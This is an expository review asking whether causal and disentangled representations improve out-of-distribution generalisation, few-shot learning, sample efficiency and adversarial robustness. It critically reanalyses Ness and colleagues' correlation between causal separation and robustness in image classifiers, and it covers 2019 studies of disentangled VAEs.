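# Does causal representation learning improve out-of-distribution generalisation, few-shot learning and sample efficiency?

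## What a disentangled causal representation is, and the benefits claimed for it

A neural network that classifies photographs first turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, a vector, and works out its answer from that. The vector is called a representation, and the part of the network that computes it is called an encoder. Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for representations whose numbers stand for the things that produced the data, together with how those things affect one another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, described the task as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". Its advocates expect models built on such representations to keep working when conditions change, to learn new tasks from a few examples, and to need less data in general. Researchers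 use "disentangled" for at least three different properties, so anyone testing these expectations needs to be clear about which one they mean.

### A cube on a table

Suppose a camera photographs a table with a cube on it, a robot finger that can push the cube, and a lamp overhead. Four things vary between photographs: the finger's position F, the cube's position C, the cube's material M (wood or metal) and the lamp's brightness L. Each is a factor of variation, meaning a property of the scene that can change and that affects the data. The camera turns the four values into an image x of many thousands of pixels through the mixing function, written $x = g(F, C, M, L)$. The name fits because turning up the lamp changes nearly every pixel, although only one property of the scene has changed. An encoder has to reverse this process using only x.

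A structural causal model adds an account of how the factors themselves come about. Each variable gets an assignment that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

$$F := U_F, \quad C := f(F, U_C), \quad M := U_M, \quad L := U_L$$

Here $U_C$ covers whatever else affects where the cube ends up, such as a little slipping. The assignments run in one direction only. In a set of photographs, the positions of the finger and the cube predict each other equally well, but if someone lifts the cube and puts it down elsewhere, the finger stays where it was. Lifting the cube is an intervention, a change that sets or shifts one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from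 soft ones, which change how it depends on its causes. Lifting the cube to a chosen spot is a hard intervention. Oiling the table is a soft one, because the same push now sends the cube further.

### Three properties under one name

"Disentangled" most commonly means that each factor has its own coordinate. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define it as a one-to-one matching between factors and coordinates (or groups of coordinates), so that varying one factor changes only its own coordinate. A disentangled representation of the photographs would have four coordinates, one each for finger, cube, material and lamp. Most work of this type also assumes that the factors are statistically independent.

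Someone who only wants to tell metal from wood may not need full disentanglement. Suppose the photographer shot most of the metal cubes in the evening, with the lamp turned up. Brightness then predicts the material, although the two are otherwise unrelated. This is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but can vanish or reverse elsewhere. A causal/confounder split puts what determines the label in one part of the representation and what merely correlates with it in another, so that a classifier can drop the second part. Wang and Jordan define this goal separately from disentanglement in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes "dog" the correct label, but adding grass does not, however often dogs and grass appear together. They therefore score a feature Z by the probability that switching it on would produce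 the label, among cases where both are absent: $P(Y(Z{=}z) = y \mid Z \neq z, Y \neq y)$.

The most demanding meaning is the full causal representation, which includes the causal variables and the graph of arrows between them. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) state the aim as provably recovering both, up to certain ambiguities. Here the variables may depend on each other, as finger and cube do. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that work on independent factors is the special case of a graph with no arrows. They add that this case is too narrow for objects such as forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which one would still want to represent separately.

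Evidence for one of these properties may not be evidence for the others. If a split representation survives a change of lighting, the part it keeps could still mix the cube's grain and gloss across the same coordinates, so the result does not show that each factor has its own coordinate. Conversely, a classifier can fail under new lighting even when all four factors have clean coordinates. The brightness coordinate predicts the label in the training photographs, so ordinary training will put weight on it, and the classifier will then fail in dim light much as it would with a tangled representation. Separating the factors makes it possible to ignore the lamp, but does not by itself make the learner do so.

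A representation can keep finger and cube in separate coordinates and still contain no information about which pushes which. Yao, Rancati and colleagues distinguish the assumptions needed to find the variables from the stronger ones needed to find the arrows between them in the causal graph. Conversely, *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows in simulation that a method can recover a perfect graph from a representation that still mixes its variables. The paper also shows that the kind of recovery a user needs depends on the task. To adjust for a common cause of a treatment and its outcome, an analyst can use any invertible re-expression of that cause, and several such causes may even stay mixed together. Estimating the size of an effect on a hidden outcome generally requires that outcome on its own scale.

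### Why unlabelled photographs are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on photographs alone, which would be the easiest method, cannot in general produce a representation with one coordinate per factor. For two or more independent factors z, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor ($\partial f_i(u) / \partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for all i and j).

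With Gaussian factors the reason is easy to see. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables, say lamp brightness and finger position in suitable units, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad z_2' = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$$

Both new variables have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the two old variances, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The rotated pair is therefore as valid a set of independent factors as the original. A decoder (the network that turns a representation back into a picture) can undo the rotation and then draw the scene, producing the same photographs with the same frequencies. The two pairs therefore can't be told apart from photographs alone, however many there are. For factors with other distributions, the proof transforms each into a normal variable,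 rotates them, and then reverses the transformation.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, so a method could still succeed in practice if real scenes have some structure that a suitable network exploits. The success would then depend on that structure, so a researcher who reports success ought to say what the structure is.

Weak supervision avoids the problem by using partial information in place of labels. For example, two frames of a video might differ only in the lamp. In the true factors, one coordinate differs and the others agree exactly. In the rotated version, the lamp's change affects both $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, so neither agrees, and the pair of frames rules out the rotation. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, in which the learner needs to know how many factors changed between the two pictures, but not which ones. The other conditions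 are demanding. The factors must be independent and continuous, the mixing function must be smooth with a smooth inverse, and the data must be unlimited. The pairs must also vary enough in which factors they share that, for every factor, there can be two pairs whose sets of shared factors overlap in that factor alone. Any model of the assumed form that fits the pairs then recovers the true factors, though their order may differ and each coordinate may be separately re-expressed. This kind of guarantee is called identifiability.

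Their practical algorithm does not need the number of changes. It measures how much each coordinate differs between the two pictures, sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences, and forces the coordinates below it to agree. Other kinds of partial information also work. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses labels for some of the factors, pairs known to match in a given factor, and pairs where the learner knows which picture has more of a given factor.

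The cube breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because moving the finger also moves the cube, so the two are not independent. For linked variables, theorists mostly use data from several domains (sources with their own distributions, such as different laboratories), interventions, or sequences in time. Yao, Rancati and colleagues found that 31 existing identifiability results are special cases of one recipe, in which the learner aligns the representation with something known to stay the same across parts of the data. This shared property need not be causal, so the guarantee for a method with "causal" in its name may come from an ordinary symmetry in the data. That makes it harder to attribute the method's successes to causality.

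### Scoring a representation

Where researchers built the data themselves they know the true factors, and they can score how well a representation matches them. Two scores recur in the literature. DCI disentanglement trains a small predictor, a probe, to recover the factors from the representation, and records what share $P_{ij}$ of coordinate i's usefulness goes to factor j. In the definition that Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate, coordinate i scores 1 minus the entropy of its shares, with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of factors. That gives 1 if the coordinate serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally, and the overall score is a weighted average. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate so as to make the total correlation as large as possible, and then averages:

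$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} |\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})|$$

*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still relies on this pairing, so the score is in current use.

Each score can mislead. Eastwood and colleagues note that a representation that mixes the factors evenly by a linear map gets the worst possible DCI score of 0, even though a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly. MCC, by contrast, overstates separation when factors are correlated, as the positions of the finger and cube are. Suppose that, in standardised units, one coordinate is twice the finger's position plus the cube's, and the other is the finger's position plus twice the cube's. This representation scores 0.89 if the positions are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, though the encoder is no better. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026)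 derived the general result in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, showing that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation grows. In their tests, a representation that kept only one factor scored a perfect 1, and pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. A high MCC on causally linked factors is therefore weak evidence of separation without other checks.

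### What would count as a benefit

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. For a predictor g trained on a distribution P, Schölkopf and colleagues write the matching error as the expected loss under another distribution $P^\dagger$:

$$R_{P^\dagger}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger}[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))]$$

A stricter version takes the worst value over all the distributions that a given list of permitted interventions can produce. Either number means little unless the reader knows which $P^\dagger$, or which interventions, the experimenter chose.

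Few-shot learning is measured by a model's accuracy on a new task or domain after it has trained on something else and then seen a small fixed number of labelled examples, perhaps five or twenty. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on any task. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues measured it as accuracy from 100 labels divided by accuracy from 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. This ratio can rank a less accurate representation above a more accurate one. A representation that allows 50 per cent accuracy at both sizes scores 1, while one that climbs from 80 to 100 per cent scores 0.8.

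"Changed conditions" covers several different things, and the cube photographs can illustrate each.

| Kind of shift | In the photographs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input frequencies | The finger, and so the cube, is at the left edge much more often | How a given picture maps to its label |
| Changed mechanism | Someone oils the table, and each push moves the cube further | Every other mechanism |
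| Reversed spurious correlation | Metal cubes, brightly lit in training, now stand in dim light | What makes a cube metal |
| New combinations of factors | Metal cubes stood only on the right in training and now stand on the left | The range of each factor taken singly |
| New factor values | The lamp is brighter than in any training picture | Possibly all the mechanisms |

A model that relies on a correlation can do worse than chance when that correlation is reversed in the test data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report results on Colored MNIST, a two-way classification of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label. When the test data reversed this correlation, ordinary training that minimises average error (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) fell to around 10 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. New factor values pose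 a different problem. An identifiability theorem describes the representation only over the range of values in the data, so it implies nothing about how an encoder will represent a lamp brighter than any in the training data.

### Why separate mechanisms should help

The case for all three benefits starts from what Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes, and the principle holds that the mechanisms in a system neither influence nor carry information about one another. They give the example of weather stations with altitude A and average temperature T, where altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so P(A) differs between them, but the physics in P(T|A) is nearly the same in both. A model that factorises the joint distribution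 as P(A)P(T|A) can therefore reuse P(T|A) in the other country. A model that uses P(T)P(A|T) cannot reuse P(A|T) in this way, because $P(A|T) = P(T|A)P(A)/P(T)$ by Bayes' rule, and a change in P(A) changes both P(T) and P(A|T).

From this they draw the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms. Oiling the table changes P(C|F) but not the finger, the material or the lamp, even though many pixels change. If most real changes are like this, a model made of causal mechanisms should lose accuracy only where a mechanism it uses has changed. This is the argument for OOD generalisation. Predictors that use only the causes of the label also have a worst-case guarantee, under conditions that real data may not meet.

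The few-shot argument follows from the same hypothesis. A model that has to adjust to the oiled table can keep three of its four mechanisms and re-estimate one, so it should need fewer examples than a model in which every parameter has to shift a little. This depends on the change being sparse and on the learner identifying which mechanism changed, which also takes examples.

The argument for sample efficiency is slightly different and assumes that most tasks involve few factors. To learn whether the cube is left of the middle, a learner with a coordinate for the cube's position needs to find that coordinate and a threshold. With a rotated representation, it has to combine several coordinates. But many learners don't benefit from this difference. Ridge regression, a standard linear method that penalises the sum of squared weights, makes exactly the same predictions before and after a rotation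 because the rotation leaves the penalty unchanged. Disentangling by undoing a rotation therefore doesn't help it at any sample size. A method that favours solutions with few coordinates can benefit, and so can a decision tree, which splits on one coordinate at a time. Any benefit therefore depends on both the representation and the downstream predictor, which is the model trained on top of it for a task.

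Some researchers claim more than this reasoning supports. Komanduri and colleagues write that identifiability implies robustness and generalisation, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe the field's premise as the idea that the downstream learner gets these "for free". The classifier that relies on its lamp coordinate is a counterexample to the general claim, because its representation matches the true factors perfectly and it still fails in dim light. Yao, Huang and colleagues are more cautious, and say that what makes learned representations useful for causal tasks is not well understood.

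Schölkopf and colleagues ask why one should not simply train a huge model on data varied enough to include the relevant interventions, and they concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do better on OOD benchmarks in the short term. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data are varied enough, and that if they are not, the worst-case error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. This is a fair point, but nobody can check in advance that future changes will be sparse either. Their more useful claim is that where the causal assumptions hold, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them. An experimenter who controls the data can test this by making the assumptions hold and comparing the two.

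## Four causal image classifiers under adversarial attack

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested four published classifiers that each try to separate causal factors from confounders. They used ordinary image datasets, for which the true factors are unknown. They attacked all four classifiers and checked whether the ones with cleaner separation lost less accuracy. They found a strong correlation, and suggested that other researchers study OOD generalisation, few-shot learning and sample efficiency next. The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because it depends on one classifier that was not designed to withstand attacks.

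### Why a causal split might stop an attack

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ness and colleagues used white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to each pixel. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

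$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each colour value changes by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moving the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes the classifier err. The study's seven settings were FGSM, four versions of PGD (20 or 40 steps, each with two distance measures) and two versions of Carlini–Wagner.

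Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) give the causal argument in *CausalAdv*. A person who looks at an attacked photograph of a metal cube still sees a metal cube, so the attack can't have changed whatever makes it metal. It must have exploited something that merely correlates with the label, and a classifier that ignored such correlations would be safe. But the encoder computes the causal part of the representation from pixels too, so a small change in the pixels could corrupt that part without changing the cube.

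### Averaging over the confounder

Three of the four classifiers, CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE, approximate a formula called the back-door adjustment. If S stands for the confounding features, such as the lighting, an ordinary classifier's prediction amounts to $\sum_s P(Y|X,s)P(s|X)$. The adjustment replaces the last factor:

$$P(Y|do(X)) = \sum_s P(Y|X,s)\,P(s)$$

The notation do(X) means that X is set from outside, so it no longer depends on S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X is a glossy patch on the cube. Among cubes with the patch, 90 per cent are metal under a bright lamp and 50 per cent under a dim one. The lamp is bright in half of all photographs, but in 80 per cent of those with a glossy patch. The ordinary predicted probability of metal is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is lower because it uses the share of bright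 lamps in all photographs rather than in those with a glossy patch.

With real images, nobody can list every value s of S, and a classifier first has to identify S. The four models separate causal from confounding signals in very different ways.

CAMA comes from *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020). It is a generative classifier: it models how a label gives rise to an image, then uses Bayes' rule to pick the label that best explains a given image. It does not use the back-door formula. Its decoder generates an image from the label, a style code, and a code for manipulations such as shifts. The manipulation code is fixed at zero for clean training images. Ness and colleagues also trained CAMA on horizontally shifted images, but never on attacked ones.

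CaaM, from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, applies a mask to the network's features x and gives the remainder to the confounder:

$$c = \sigma(z) \odot x, \qquad s = \sigma(-z) \odot x$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each mask value to a number between 0 and 1, and since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the two parts add up to x. The training procedure uses s to sort the images into groups with similar contexts, then penalises the causal branch unless one classifier works in every group. If most birds in the training set stand on the ground, grouping by background makes the ground useless for telling birds from bears. But grouping too coarsely can hide useful features. Wang and colleagues found that a split containing all the sky pictures also contained all the birds with open wings, so the model learned to ignore wings. They built CaaM to recognise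 objects in unusual surroundings. Their paper uses "adversarial training" to mean a contest between the two branches, without any attacked images.

CausalAdv extracts the causal part and the style part from the encoder's output with two orthogonal linear maps. Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume that the encoder's output is Gaussian and that orthogonality takes account of its covariance, which makes the two parts statistically independent. A second classifier predicts the label from the style part plus noise, on both clean and attacked images, so that the link between style and label stays the same under attack.

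DICE, the fourth model, finds the pixels that most affect a reference classifier's loss and blanks them out, which leaves a confounder image. It stores these images (20 in this study) and adds them to other images to imitate the sum over s. Like CausalAdv, it trains on images attacked with PGD.

### Measuring the split

Since DCI and MCC need the true factors, Ness and colleagues used distance correlation instead, a measure that Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008). For N images, one computes the distance between every pair of causal codes and between every pair of confounder codes. Subtracting the row and column means from each table of distances, and adding back the overall mean, gives two centred tables A and B. Then

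$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(C,S) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{DC}(C,S) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(C,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(C,C)\,\mathrm{dCov}(S,S)}}$$

Distance correlation is high when images with very different causal codes also tend to have very different confounder codes. Unlike ordinary correlation, it is zero only if the two are independent, and it can compare vectors of different lengths. The separation score is 1 − DC(C,S), so 1 means independence.

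Ness and colleagues trained each model on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes). CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE all used ResNet-18, while CAMA kept its own design. Four models on three datasets give twelve points. The table lists their measurements. Accuracy under attack is averaged over the seven settings, and each cell is in the order MNIST / CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100.

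| Model | Trained on attacked images | Separation score | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | No | 0.916 / 0.930 / 0.905 | 95.6 / 35.1 / 15.2 | 81.8 / 23.3 / 9.2 |
| CaaM | No | 0.016 / 0.064 / 0.315 | 99.6 / 83.6 / 54.7 | 18.3 / 4.5 / 1.7 |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 0.715 / 0.845 / 0.896 | 99.3 / 80.5 / 52.4 | 97.4 / 45.4 / 23.7 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.743 / 0.332 / 0.196 | 99.1 / 79.3 / 52.1 | 97.0 / 39.7 / 22.3 |

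The main result was a correlation of −0.820 (p = 0.001) between separation and the absolute loss of accuracy (clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack). When the loss was measured as a share of clean accuracy, the correlation was −0.720 (p = 0.008). Separation did not correlate significantly with clean accuracy (−0.275) or with accuracy under attack (0.429).

Ness and colleagues also trained decoders to rebuild the image from each part of the code. Models whose confounder part held more pixel detail lost a larger share of their accuracy (r = 0.597, p = 0.040). This is one of twenty correlations in their main table, so a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

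### What the correlation rests on

CaaM has the lowest separation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it loses by far the most accuracy on all three datasets. But it was not trained on attacked or shifted images, and ordinary networks also collapse under white-box attack, so disentanglement isn't needed to explain its losses.

Recalculating the correlation from all twelve published points reproduces the figure of −0.82, but this depends heavily on CaaM. Without CaaM's three points, the correlation weakens to −0.48, which is not significant on nine points (p ≈ 0.19). Leaving out any one of the other models instead gives a correlation between −0.77 and −0.91. The twelve points are also not independent, because each of the four models contributes three results. Averaging each model's results over the datasets leaves four points with a correlation of −0.89, but with so few points the p-value is still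 about 0.11.

CausalAdv and DICE make a fairer comparison, since both use the same network and both train on attacked images. On CIFAR-100 their separation scores are 0.896 and 0.196, about the widest gap between any two models in the study if CaaM's extreme scores are excluded. CausalAdv loses 28.7 points and DICE loses 29.8. On CIFAR-10 their separation scores differ by 0.51, and CausalAdv loses 4.5 points less than DICE. Separation may help a little here, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

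Zhang, Gong and colleagues' own experiments suggest a similarly modest effect. One version of CausalAdv becomes standard adversarial training when its style terms are switched off, so comparing the two shows what the causal part adds. On CIFAR-10, the style terms raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.92 to 54.44 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 83.56 to 80.42. The gain over TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, was 0.9 points. In Ness and colleagues' results, CausalAdv beats CaaM by 41 points under attack on the same dataset, but most of that gap probably comes from training on attacked images.

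CAMA is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it never trained on attacked images yet lost only 6 to 14 points. This is partly because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15.2 per cent, so it could lose no more than 15.2 points, while CaaM lost 53. A classifier that gave every image the same label would lose nothing. Zhang, Zhang and Li had tested CAMA on only a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and Ness and colleagues reused that design for ten and a hundred classes, which may be why CAMA did so badly.

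CAMA's robustness may also partly reflect the choice of attacks. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients, and accuracy fell from 32.19 to 3.38 per cent. This result needs some caution, because such figures vary a lot between papers. For one version of CausalAdv on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network and the same set of attacks, *CausalDiff* reports 24.36 per cent, while CausalAdv's inventors report 51.56. But if CAMA does fail under a stronger attack, the model with the highest separation score is not robust, and the correlation loses the other model it depended on.

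### What the separation score measures

A model can also get a high score when one of its two codes is empty, because an empty code is independent of the other. CausalAdv's confounder code is nearly empty. A decoder using it rebuilt the images with an error only about 0.6 per cent lower than a decoder given a constant input. CausalAdv's high score therefore doesn't show that it has separated causal features from background, since random noise in place of the confounder code would score well too. Ness and colleagues mention that earlier work on separating style from content treats a nearly empty code as a failure, but they leave open whether it is one here.

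The scores also depend on which signals are chosen to represent the causal and confounding parts. For CAMA, the causal code was the decoder's internal representation of the label, and the confounder was the style code. A score above 0.9 therefore means that style carries little information about the label, not that the model has divided the contents of an image in two. CaaM, by contrast, is at a disadvantage because both its parts are masked copies of the same features, which are almost identical wherever the mask is near one half.

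Even within a single training run, more separation did not always bring more robustness. Ness and colleagues tracked DICE during training on CIFAR-100 and found that, after a certain point, separation rose while accuracy under PGD fell. They suggest overfitting as the reason, which is plausible.

### Later attempts to isolate disentanglement

A better test would keep the model and data fixed and vary only the disentanglement. CausalDiff comes closest. This defence uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model generates each image from two codes, S for what determines the label and Z for the rest. Training penalises the mutual information between the codes, a measure of how much information they share. At test time the method cleans the image, searches for the S and Z that best regenerate it, and classifies from S alone. On CIFAR-10 it averaged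 86.39 per cent accuracy over three attacks, against 82.38 for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

With the penalty's weight set to zero and the cleaning step left out, accuracy under the hardest attack was 65.04 per cent. The best weight gave 69.14 per cent, so most of the robustness was present without the penalty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that disentanglement helps. The result is in that direction, but their test set had 512 images, so the difference amounts to 21 of them, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two figures are treated as independent samples. The weight was also the best of several they tried.

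In another experiment that bears on the gap in the causal argument, the researchers skipped both the cleaning and the search and took S straight from the encoder. Clean accuracy was 91.99 per cent, and accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. The codes had been trained with the disentanglement penalty, so the attack must have worked through S itself. Any protection CausalDiff offers therefore depends on how it infers the codes, since having a separate causal code was not enough.

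The paper also includes a toy study on 2,000 artificial points whose hidden causes were known. Eight hidden numbers determined the label, and eight more affected the data but not the label. Under a strong attack, a model with separate codes kept 71.8 per cent accuracy and a model with one joint code kept 61.4 per cent. This is cleaner evidence, from data built to match the model's assumptions. But the two models still differ in structure, since the first classifies from part of its code and the second from all of it.

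Other recent work combines disentanglement with other changes. *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that its method, which separates the features of a large pretrained image-and-text model, resists attacks better than Tip-Adapter, another way of adapting such a model. Because this compares two whole methods, it doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, combine a disentangling loss with adversarial training and a step that estimates whether the background is helping or misleading the classifier. They argue that suppressing background indiscriminately discards useful features, a problem similar to the one Wang and colleagues had with wings. *CausAdv* (2024), which describes a detector of attacked images and is unrelated to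 CausalAdv, points out that many causal defences have not been tested beyond small datasets such as CIFAR.

A rival account attributes the success of attacks to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit the resulting interference, because a small push along many overlapping features can add up to a large false signal for another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, mostly in simplified models, that superposition is sufficient for such attacks, but leaves open whether it is necessary. On this account, overlap between two causal features would be as dangerous as overlap between a causal feature and the background, so a classifier could score a perfect 1 on the causal/confounder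 split and still be vulnerable.

### The three benefits left open

Ness and colleagues acknowledge that four architectures and three fairly simple datasets make it hard to draw definite conclusions, that they could have measured other things, and that other researchers might have chosen different signals for C and S. They still call the correlation "strong evidence" that causally disentangled representations help robustness, but the twelve data points can't support a claim that strong.

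They close by calling for work on OOD generalisation, few-shot learning and sample efficiency, and hope their way of measuring disentanglement will be useful there. The separation score would need replacing for OOD generalisation. In the cube photographs, metal cubes mostly stand in bright light, so material and brightness are dependent in the data. An encoder that recovered both exactly would produce dependent codes and score below 1, and a stronger spurious correlation would lower its score further. The encoder could raise its score by distorting one of the codes. Researchers can avoid this by generating the data themselves and comparing each code with the true factor.

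## Label counts in large studies of disentangled autoencoders

Ness and colleagues left sample efficiency as an open question in 2023, but two large studies had tested it in 2019 for ordinary disentanglement, where each factor has its own coordinate. One found no reliable gain and the other found faster learning, although Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem worked on both. The studies used different tasks, measures and definitions of few labels. Later work suggests that much of the gain came from how easily a simple predictor can recover the factors from the representation, which is possible without a separate coordinate for each factor.

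### How the autoencoders learn a code

Both studies used variational autoencoders (VAEs). Given a photograph x of the cube, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the code. Training draws a code z at random from the resulting normal distribution q(z|x), and a decoder tries to rebuild the photograph from z. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

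The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when q(z|x) differs from p(z), a fixed distribution whose coordinates are independent. A plain VAE has β = 1, while β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a larger value. Averaged over all images, the penalty equals the mutual information between image and code, plus the divergence of the overall distribution of codes from p(z). A larger β therefore makes the code carry less information about the image and pushes its coordinates towards independence. The aim is for each coordinate to represent one factor, though by the impossibility theorem independence alone can't guarantee this.

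### Predicting factors from 100 labels

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They used β-VAE and five related methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. Four of the data sets are versions of dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and position. One version is plain, and the others add random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The other three data sets are Cars3D (rendered cars), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and Shapes3D (objects in a coloured room). All the images were 64 pixels square, and every code had ten coordinates.

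The downstream task was to recover each factor's value from the code. For each factor, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which uses weighted sums of the coordinates, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They trained each model with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples. On the dSprites versions, and to some degree on Shapes3D, accuracy was higher for codes with higher disentanglement scores. But the ratio of accuracy at 100 labels to accuracy at 10,000 did not reliably rise with disentanglement.

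Besides favouring some less accurate codes, this ratio can miss a real benefit, as three invented codes show.

| Code | Accuracy with 100 labels (%) | Accuracy with 10,000 labels (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| B | 75 | 100 | 0.75 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 0.91 |

Code C has the best ratio, but it is less accurate with 10,000 labels than A is with 100. If disentangling turned A into B, a user with 100 labels would gain 15 points of accuracy and the ratio would stay the same. The 2019 result is therefore compatible with a useful gain when labels are few, at least on the data sets where disentanglement and accuracy rose together.

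That link with accuracy is also hard to interpret because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, some disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information a code holds about the factors. For example, they computed DCI by training boosted trees to predict the factors, which is almost the same as the downstream task.

Most of the codes were also not well disentangled. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less correlated, but often made the means, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. Locatello and colleagues warned that better-disentangled models might give a different answer. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of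 Disentangled Representations* (2020), softened the conclusion to say that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

### Puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task, based on the Raven's matrices used in human IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the bottom right one missing, plus six candidate answers. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. In one example, these are background colour, viewing angle and object shape. Their values differ from row to row, so the solver has to use the two complete rows to work out which factors stay constant, and then find the candidate that continues the third row. There the answer is a cylinder, seen from a particular angle, against a lighter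 blue background. The wrong candidates are close to the right one, but each breaks the pattern in at least one constant factor.

The researchers trained 360 encoders on single pictures from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using the same six methods as the other study. For each encoder they trained ten reasoning networks, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the pictures' codes in pairs, combine the results and score each candidate.

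The FactorVAE score was the disentanglement measure that best predicted success. It measures how reliably the coordinate that changes least identifies a factor held fixed while the others vary. The rank correlation between this score and puzzle accuracy was 0.69 on dSprites and 0.59 on Shapes3D after 1,000 training steps, but had fallen to 0.32 and −0.13 after 100,000. The accuracy gap between the more and less disentangled halves of the encoders was modest, at most about 7 percentage points on dSprites and 5 on Shapes3D. It shrank late in training, when average accuracy was around 80 per cent on dSprites and 90 per cent on Shapes3D.

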